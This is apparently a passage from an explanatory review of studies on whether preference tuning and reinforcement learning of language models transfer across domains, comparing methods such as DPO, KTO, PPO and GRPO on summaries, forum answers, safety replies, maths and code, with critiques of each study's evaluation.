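- The recipe repeats: another team follows the same procedure with dermatology questions and gets a better dermatology model.
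- The model transfers: the cardiology model itself gets better at dermatology, although it trained on no dermatology questions.
- General skills survive: the cardiology model still writes code, follows instructions and does arithmetic as well as it did before.

One of these claims can be true without the others. UltraMedical's smaller model did better than Llama 3 8B Instruct on medical exams but worse on school maths, a general skill. The claims also need different tests. Developers need new training data in every field to show that a recipe can be repeated, but they must keep the target field out of the training data to show transfer.

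### From Reddit posts to news articles

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares six training methods on test data that differ from the training data in topic or style. The experiments start from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each experiment has a source domain with human preferences and a target domain without them.

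| Task | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit posts | News articles from CNN and the Daily Mail |
| Helpful answers | A Reddit forum on engineering | A Reddit forum on cookery |
| Safe replies | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm |

The methods were SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO and two relatives of DPO.

- KTO's loss for a single answer marked good is $1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0)\big)$, where $z_0$ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model, and for a bad answer the sign inside $\sigma$ flips.
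- ORPO needs no reference model, and its loss is $-\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log\frac{o(y_w)}{o(y_l)}\big)$, where $o = p/(1-p)$ is the odds of an answer.

For the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano compared each output with a human-written one from the dataset, in random order. The table shows how often it chose Llama's news summaries. The gap, in brackets, is the win rate on Reddit posts minus the win rate on news.

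| Method | Reddit data only | SFT on news, preferences from Reddit | News data made by a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 36.1% (23.5) | 54.9% (11.3) | 83.4% (12.3) |
| DPO | 38.3% (46.9) | 56.8% (11.0) | 78.5% (17.3) |
| KTO | 51.1% (30.0) | 56.4% (8.6) | 83.0% (12.4) |
| ORPO | 35.3% (25.7) | 57.1% (7.9) | 82.4% (14.4) |
| PPO | 59.7% (−15.4) | 60.1% (−15.0) | 61.4% (10.5) |
| GRPO | 58.8% (3.8) | 63.1% (−3.0) | 80.2% (7.0) |

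In the last two columns, "SFT alone" refers to a model trained only on news. The researchers report PPO's Reddit win rate in the last column as 31.9% in their text but 71.9% in their results table, so its gap there is uncertain.

With training on Reddit data only, the online methods did best on news, and DPO did poorly despite winning 85% of comparisons on Reddit posts. These results followed a round of SFT on Reddit data. Without that round, DPO reached 58.1% on news, almost level with PPO and GRPO. ORPO also did better without it, while KTO did worse. Because the ranking depends so much on the SFT stage, it is not a reliable guide to which method transfers best.

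Karouzos and colleagues measure how well a method generalises by the gap between its win rates on Reddit posts and news, and they cite the 31.8-point gap for DPO without SFT as a sign of poor transfer. However, the untuned Llama already had a gap of 29.0 points, winning 45.0% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 16.0% on news. DPO without SFT raised its win rate by 44.9 points on Reddit posts and 42.1 on news, so nearly all of the gain carried over. With SFT first, the gains were 40.2 and 22.3 points, so about half carried over. Some of the improvement on news may just come from a pretrained model learning to write summaries, which it could learn from almost any training data.

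By contrast, after SFT and DPO on Reddit data, OLMo's win rates were about 41% on Reddit posts and 40% on news, roughly where they had started, so there was no gain to transfer. When the SFT stage used a mixture of Reddit and news data, DPO on the same Reddit pairs raised the Reddit win rate to 88%. The researchers don't explain why DPO had so much more effect after SFT on the mixture.

The order of the SFT stages also mattered. Llama's win rate on news was 56.4% after SFT on news and then on Reddit, but 35.2% after the reverse. Adding a round of Reddit SFT between SFT on news and DPO raised the news win rate from 56.8% to 65.6%. The best result without using a larger model was 68.5%, from SFT on the mixture followed by DPO on Reddit preferences. A developer who has preference data from one field and plain text from another could therefore gain more by changing the SFT data than by replacing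 DPO.

### A larger model's answers

The last column, which has the highest win rates, shows a method that Karouzos and colleagues call pseudo-labelling. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote three summaries of each news article. Each summary became a preferred answer, and the human-written highlights published with the article became the rejected answer. Llama supplied the preferred answers but did not judge which answer was better, so these win rates may not be evidence for AI feedback.

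The experiment treated the larger model as a teacher and assumed its answers were better, without using a judge to compare each pair. It therefore tests how useful a teacher's text is, but provides little evidence about whether an AI model can tell a good answer from a bad one. In a check on 200 pairs, the evaluator, GPT-5-nano, preferred the teacher's summary 96.5% of the time, which is consistent with the assumption.

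SFT on the teacher's summaries gave Llama its highest win rate, 83.4%. Applied after that SFT stage, DPO lowered the win rate by about 5 points, while KTO and ORPO left it almost unchanged. This fits the stronger-teacher objection. OLMo was a partial exception, with a win rate of 72.3% after DPO and 70.5% after SFT alone.

The teacher's data also didn't help only because there was more of it. There were 287,000 news articles and only 92,000 Reddit pairs, so the researchers repeated the Llama runs with a tenth of the teacher's data. SFT scored 83.7%, KTO 84.4% and DPO 77.1%, all within 1.5 points of their scores with the full data.

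The choice of comparison answer made the teacher's advantage look larger. GPT-5-nano compared every summary with the published highlights, so a model that imitated the highlights perfectly would win about half the time, while one that imitated the teacher perfectly would win about 96.5%. SFT on the highlights gave a win rate of 54.9%, and SFT on the teacher's summaries gave one 28 points higher. Both runs used the same articles, so the difference comes from who wrote the training text. It may reflect better summaries, but it may also reflect GPT-5-nano's preference for text written by another language model.

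The researchers could have tested a judge's contribution by having the teacher write both answers in each pair, then comparing training on the judge's labels with training on random labels. If the two resulting models had scored the same, the judge would have added nothing.

### Cookery questions and unsafe requests

On the forum questions, training Llama on engineering data with SFT and DPO raised its win rate on engineering from 54.6% to 64.0%, but on cookery only from 61.4% to 62.0%, so almost none of the gain transferred. The gap between the two tuned scores was still just 2 points, because Llama had started out better at cookery. Most of the other gaps were also close to zero, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that helpfulness is largely unaffected by the change of topic, but comparison with the untuned scores suggests otherwise.

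The teacher's answers raised Llama's cookery score to 76.0% with SFT alone and 75.5% with DPO. OLMo scored 66.7% whether SFT used the teacher's answers or ordinary forum answers.

Win rates can miss whether an answer suits its domain. When a cook asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey, the Llama model trained only on engineering data explained that they keep the bird from sticking and soak up fat that might smoke or catch fire. A version whose SFT data included cookery answers talked about stock and gravy. Karouzos and colleagues report that automatic judges often score the engineering style as helpful, although a cook wouldn't answer that way. The specialists in dietetics and mental health differed from GPT-4 over similar matters of emphasis.

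For the unsafe requests, the score was the share of replies that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. Untuned Llama scored 32.9% on requests about violence and physical harm. Training on cybercrime data with SFT and KTO raised this only to 35.5%, but KTO alone raised it to 70.5%, so training on requests about one kind of harm can make replies about another kind safer. Training with KTO on the teacher's replies to requests about violence raised the score to 95.5%.

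The teacher's instructions were to decline harmful requests and offer a safe alternative. The moderation score can't show whether the tuned model learned to do both, because a model that refused every request would also score very highly. A hospital that tuned a model this way would need to check that it still answered legitimate questions about injuries and overdoses.

### Loss of diversity

The models trained on the teacher's summaries also came to write summaries with little variety. Karouzos and colleagues had each Llama model write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. To score variety, they converted the summaries to vectors that represent meaning and subtracted the average similarity between the vectors from 1. A score of 0 would mean all 16 summaries had the same meaning.

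| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| SFT on news, preferences from Reddit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| News data made by a larger model | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

With Reddit data, preference training reduced diversity compared with SFT alone. With the teacher's data, SFT alone had already reduced it to 0.07, so the teacher's text, rather than the DPO loss, was the main cause. The summaries of different articles also became alike. The DPO model used the same template for articles about food trends, Greek islands and football rules, first stating what the article discusses and then what its author argues or advises.

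The researchers conclude that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity. This holds for the teacher's data, where GRPO had a diversity of 0.25 and a win rate of 80.2%, only 3 points below SFT, but not for Reddit data, where PPO had the lowest diversity of all.

Whether low diversity is a fault depends on the domain. On another measure, summaries from models trained on the teacher's data contradicted one another less, which readers of news summaries or X-ray reports would want. A counselling service would have more reason to worry if every client received the same reply with the details changed.

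It could also make further training harder, because preference pairs and GRPO both rely on differences between answers. So a developer who plans to add judge feedback later may do better to stop SFT early or use several teachers, though Karouzos and colleagues tested neither.

### The evaluator against people

The researchers compared GPT-5-nano's judgements with people's, but only on the forum questions. Three volunteers judged 60 pairs of answers from each forum, and the researchers left out ties when calculating agreement.

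| Forum | GPT-5-nano's agreement with each volunteer | Average agreement between volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 78.0%, 72.5%, 61.7% | 69.3% |
| Cookery | 75.0%, 80.0%, 61.8% | 77.2% |

GPT-5-nano agreed with the volunteers about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a fairly low standard, since the volunteers' average kappa was 0.25 for engineering and 0.30 for cookery. The volunteers also weren't required to have expertise in either subject, so the check can't show whether an engineer or a chef would agree with GPT-5-nano. For the news summaries, where training changed the win rates most, the researchers relied on similar checks that others had made with GPT-4.

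### From maths and code to law, finance and medicine

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took 18 open models that developers had already tuned with reinforcement learning and released, and compared each with the model it started from. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and "knowledge-intensive" fields, which included medicine, law and finance.

On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the fields each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Eight of the 18 models did not improve even in their own fields. Outside their fields, three models lost more than 23 points each, while the others gained about 1.3 points on average. The 7-billion-parameter version of one coding model lost 23.3 points outside its field, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 24.3.

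Models trained only on maths gained 2.2 points on maths and 4.8 on code, and those trained only on code gained 9.5 on code and 15.4 on maths. But models trained on maths, code or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. A maths solution and a program both consist of exact steps in a fixed order, whereas a legal or financial question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document.

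They also report that gains in one knowledge-intensive field don't carry over to another, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their main example is the finance model Fino1-8B, whose accuracy fell from 6.4% to 4.8% on a legal benchmark and from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA. PubMedQA asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe", so guessing should score about 33%. Scores of 3.3% before tuning and 1.3% after suggest that the grading program could rarely find an answer in the model's output. Fino1-8B and a second finance model also lost 3.8 and 3.6 points on finance itself, so neither had a gain to transfer.

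The released models differ in their training data, algorithms and settings, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They used GRPO to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each on 40,000 problems from one area. The model was a version of Qwen previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers.

| Training problems | Maths tests | Code tests | Knowledge-intensive tests |
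|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Better | Better | Worse |
| Code | Little transfer | Better | Worse |
| Other subjects | Better | About the same | Worse |

The model trained on other subjects got significantly worse at knowledge-intensive tests, even though these were supposed to cover its own field. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that such tasks have too little in common. The training subjects may also have been a poor match for the medical, legal and financial tests, or a small model that had specialised in step-by-step reasoning may have had too little knowledge to build on. In either case, the run can't show how well a successful medical model would do in law.

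Training on one field does not always harm performance in others. When the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on maths, it gained 6.5 points on maths and 1.4 points in other fields, and both gains were statistically significant. They still count this as poor generalisation because the two gains differ by 5 points, about the same gap as with Qwen.

Most of the models in this study learned from verifiable rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI feedback. An answer key rewards the correct final answer, while a judge can also reward habits such as giving specific details or justifying a choice. Those habits may transfer better, as they seemed to for research plans, but a judge's bias towards long answers could transfer just as easily.

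### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

A model tuned on maths problems usually gets its reward from an answer key, and a model tuned on chat usually gets it from a reward model. If the two tuned models transfer differently, either the prompts or the reward could be the reason. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time. The prompts were competition maths problems, questions from the web with known answers (mostly in science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests. The reward was either an automatic check of the final answer or a score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that was not given the correct answer. Chat requests have no correct answer, so only the reward model could score the responses to them.

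| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 49.0% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 38.9% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 45.5% | 47.8% |
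| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 49.0% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

The choice of training prompts and reward hardly affected the maths and code scores, but both affected the chat scores. Training on chat prompts, only 4.4% of which were about mathematics or statistics, did almost as well on MATH500 as training on maths problems with an answer key. On chat, the reward model helped more as the prompts became more open-ended, and the best run with an answer check scored 26 points below the run trained on chat.

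The chat scores came from Qwen2 72B. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower scores to all three models it graded, but it also ranked the chat-trained model first, with 21.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 11.4% for the model trained with answer checks on web questions and 8.9% for the one trained with answer checks on maths. The chat-trained model leads under both evaluators, but the size of its lead depends on the evaluator, and no people graded the answers.

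This is closer to AI feedback than the work on answer keys is, because a learned reward model scored every chat reply. But that model was trained on human preferences, so its success doesn't show that an AI judge with a written prompt would do equally well.

### Why the two studies can both be right

Hu and colleagues found that gains from reinforcement learning often don't carry over to other fields, whereas Yin and colleagues found that training on chat improved maths and code. Both studies, however, found that training on maths improved code and that training on less structured questions could improve maths.

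The starting models explain part of the remaining difference. Yin and colleagues mainly used pretrained models, which can have the ability to solve a problem but still fail to give a usable answer. The untuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved only 32.9% of HumanEval problems, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model, but solved 90.2% after training on chat. The training probably brought out an existing ability, since chat requests are unlikely to have taught the model that much programming.

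An analysis of the MATH500 answers seems to contradict this, because it attributes the gains to fewer reasoning errors rather than better formatting. But it counts endless repetition and restating the problem as reasoning errors, and a model can learn to avoid these without learning mathematics. Repeated attempts at the AIME competition problems also suggest that the training mostly brought out ability the model already had. Training on chat raised the 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy by about half, from 7.7% to 11.7%, but raised the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts by only about a tenth, from 33.3% to 36.7%.

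When Yin and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which already followed instructions, training on chat raised HumanEval only from 54.9% to 56.7%, or three more problems. MATH500 rose from 43.6% to 47.2%, and AlpacaEval from 20.8% to 35.1%. Hu and colleagues chose released models that could already follow basic instructions, which left less of this easy improvement to find. Most specialist projects also start from such models.

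The chat training prompts also covered at least twelve subjects, whereas the maths prompts covered only one narrow subject. About 10% of the chat prompts concerned business and finance and 24% concerned technology and computing, so code was not entirely new to the chat-trained model.

Yin and colleagues used no benchmarks in law, finance or medicine. The closest they used was GPQA, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Training on chat raised the score from 43.4% to 49.0%, a gain of about 11 questions, but with two smaller reward models the scores were 41.9% and 42.9%, slightly below the untuned model's. Two runs of the half-maths, half-chat recipe with different random seeds differed by 4 points. Neither study therefore shows a dependable gain in specialist knowledge from training in another domain.

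A reward can strengthen habits that help in many fields, such as checking each step and finishing the answer, but it can't teach the model a point of law it never produces.

### Whether general skills survive

Reinforcement learning did little damage to the skills that Yin and colleagues measured. Every reinforcement learning run in the table matched or beat the untuned model on every test shown, apart from the fall on GPQA after training on web questions with an answer check. Two SFT baselines, trained on 5,000 examples each, did much worse. SFT on maths solutions lowered MATH500 from 71.6% to 65.8% and GPQA from 43.4% to 10.1%. SFT on chat conversations lowered MATH500 to 46.2%.

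These baselines don't prove that SFT is generally more harmful than reinforcement learning. Each used one public dataset, and poor targets or unsuitable settings could explain the losses. SFT on a teacher's answers was among the best methods in the news experiment, although Karouzos and colleagues did not test maths or code there.

The score of 10.1% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, which a loss of scientific knowledge alone should not cause. The model may have reached its output limit before finishing its answers, or given them in a form that the grading program couldn't read. Reading a few dozen of the failed answers would show a developer whether the model had lost knowledge or had just stopped stating its choice clearly.
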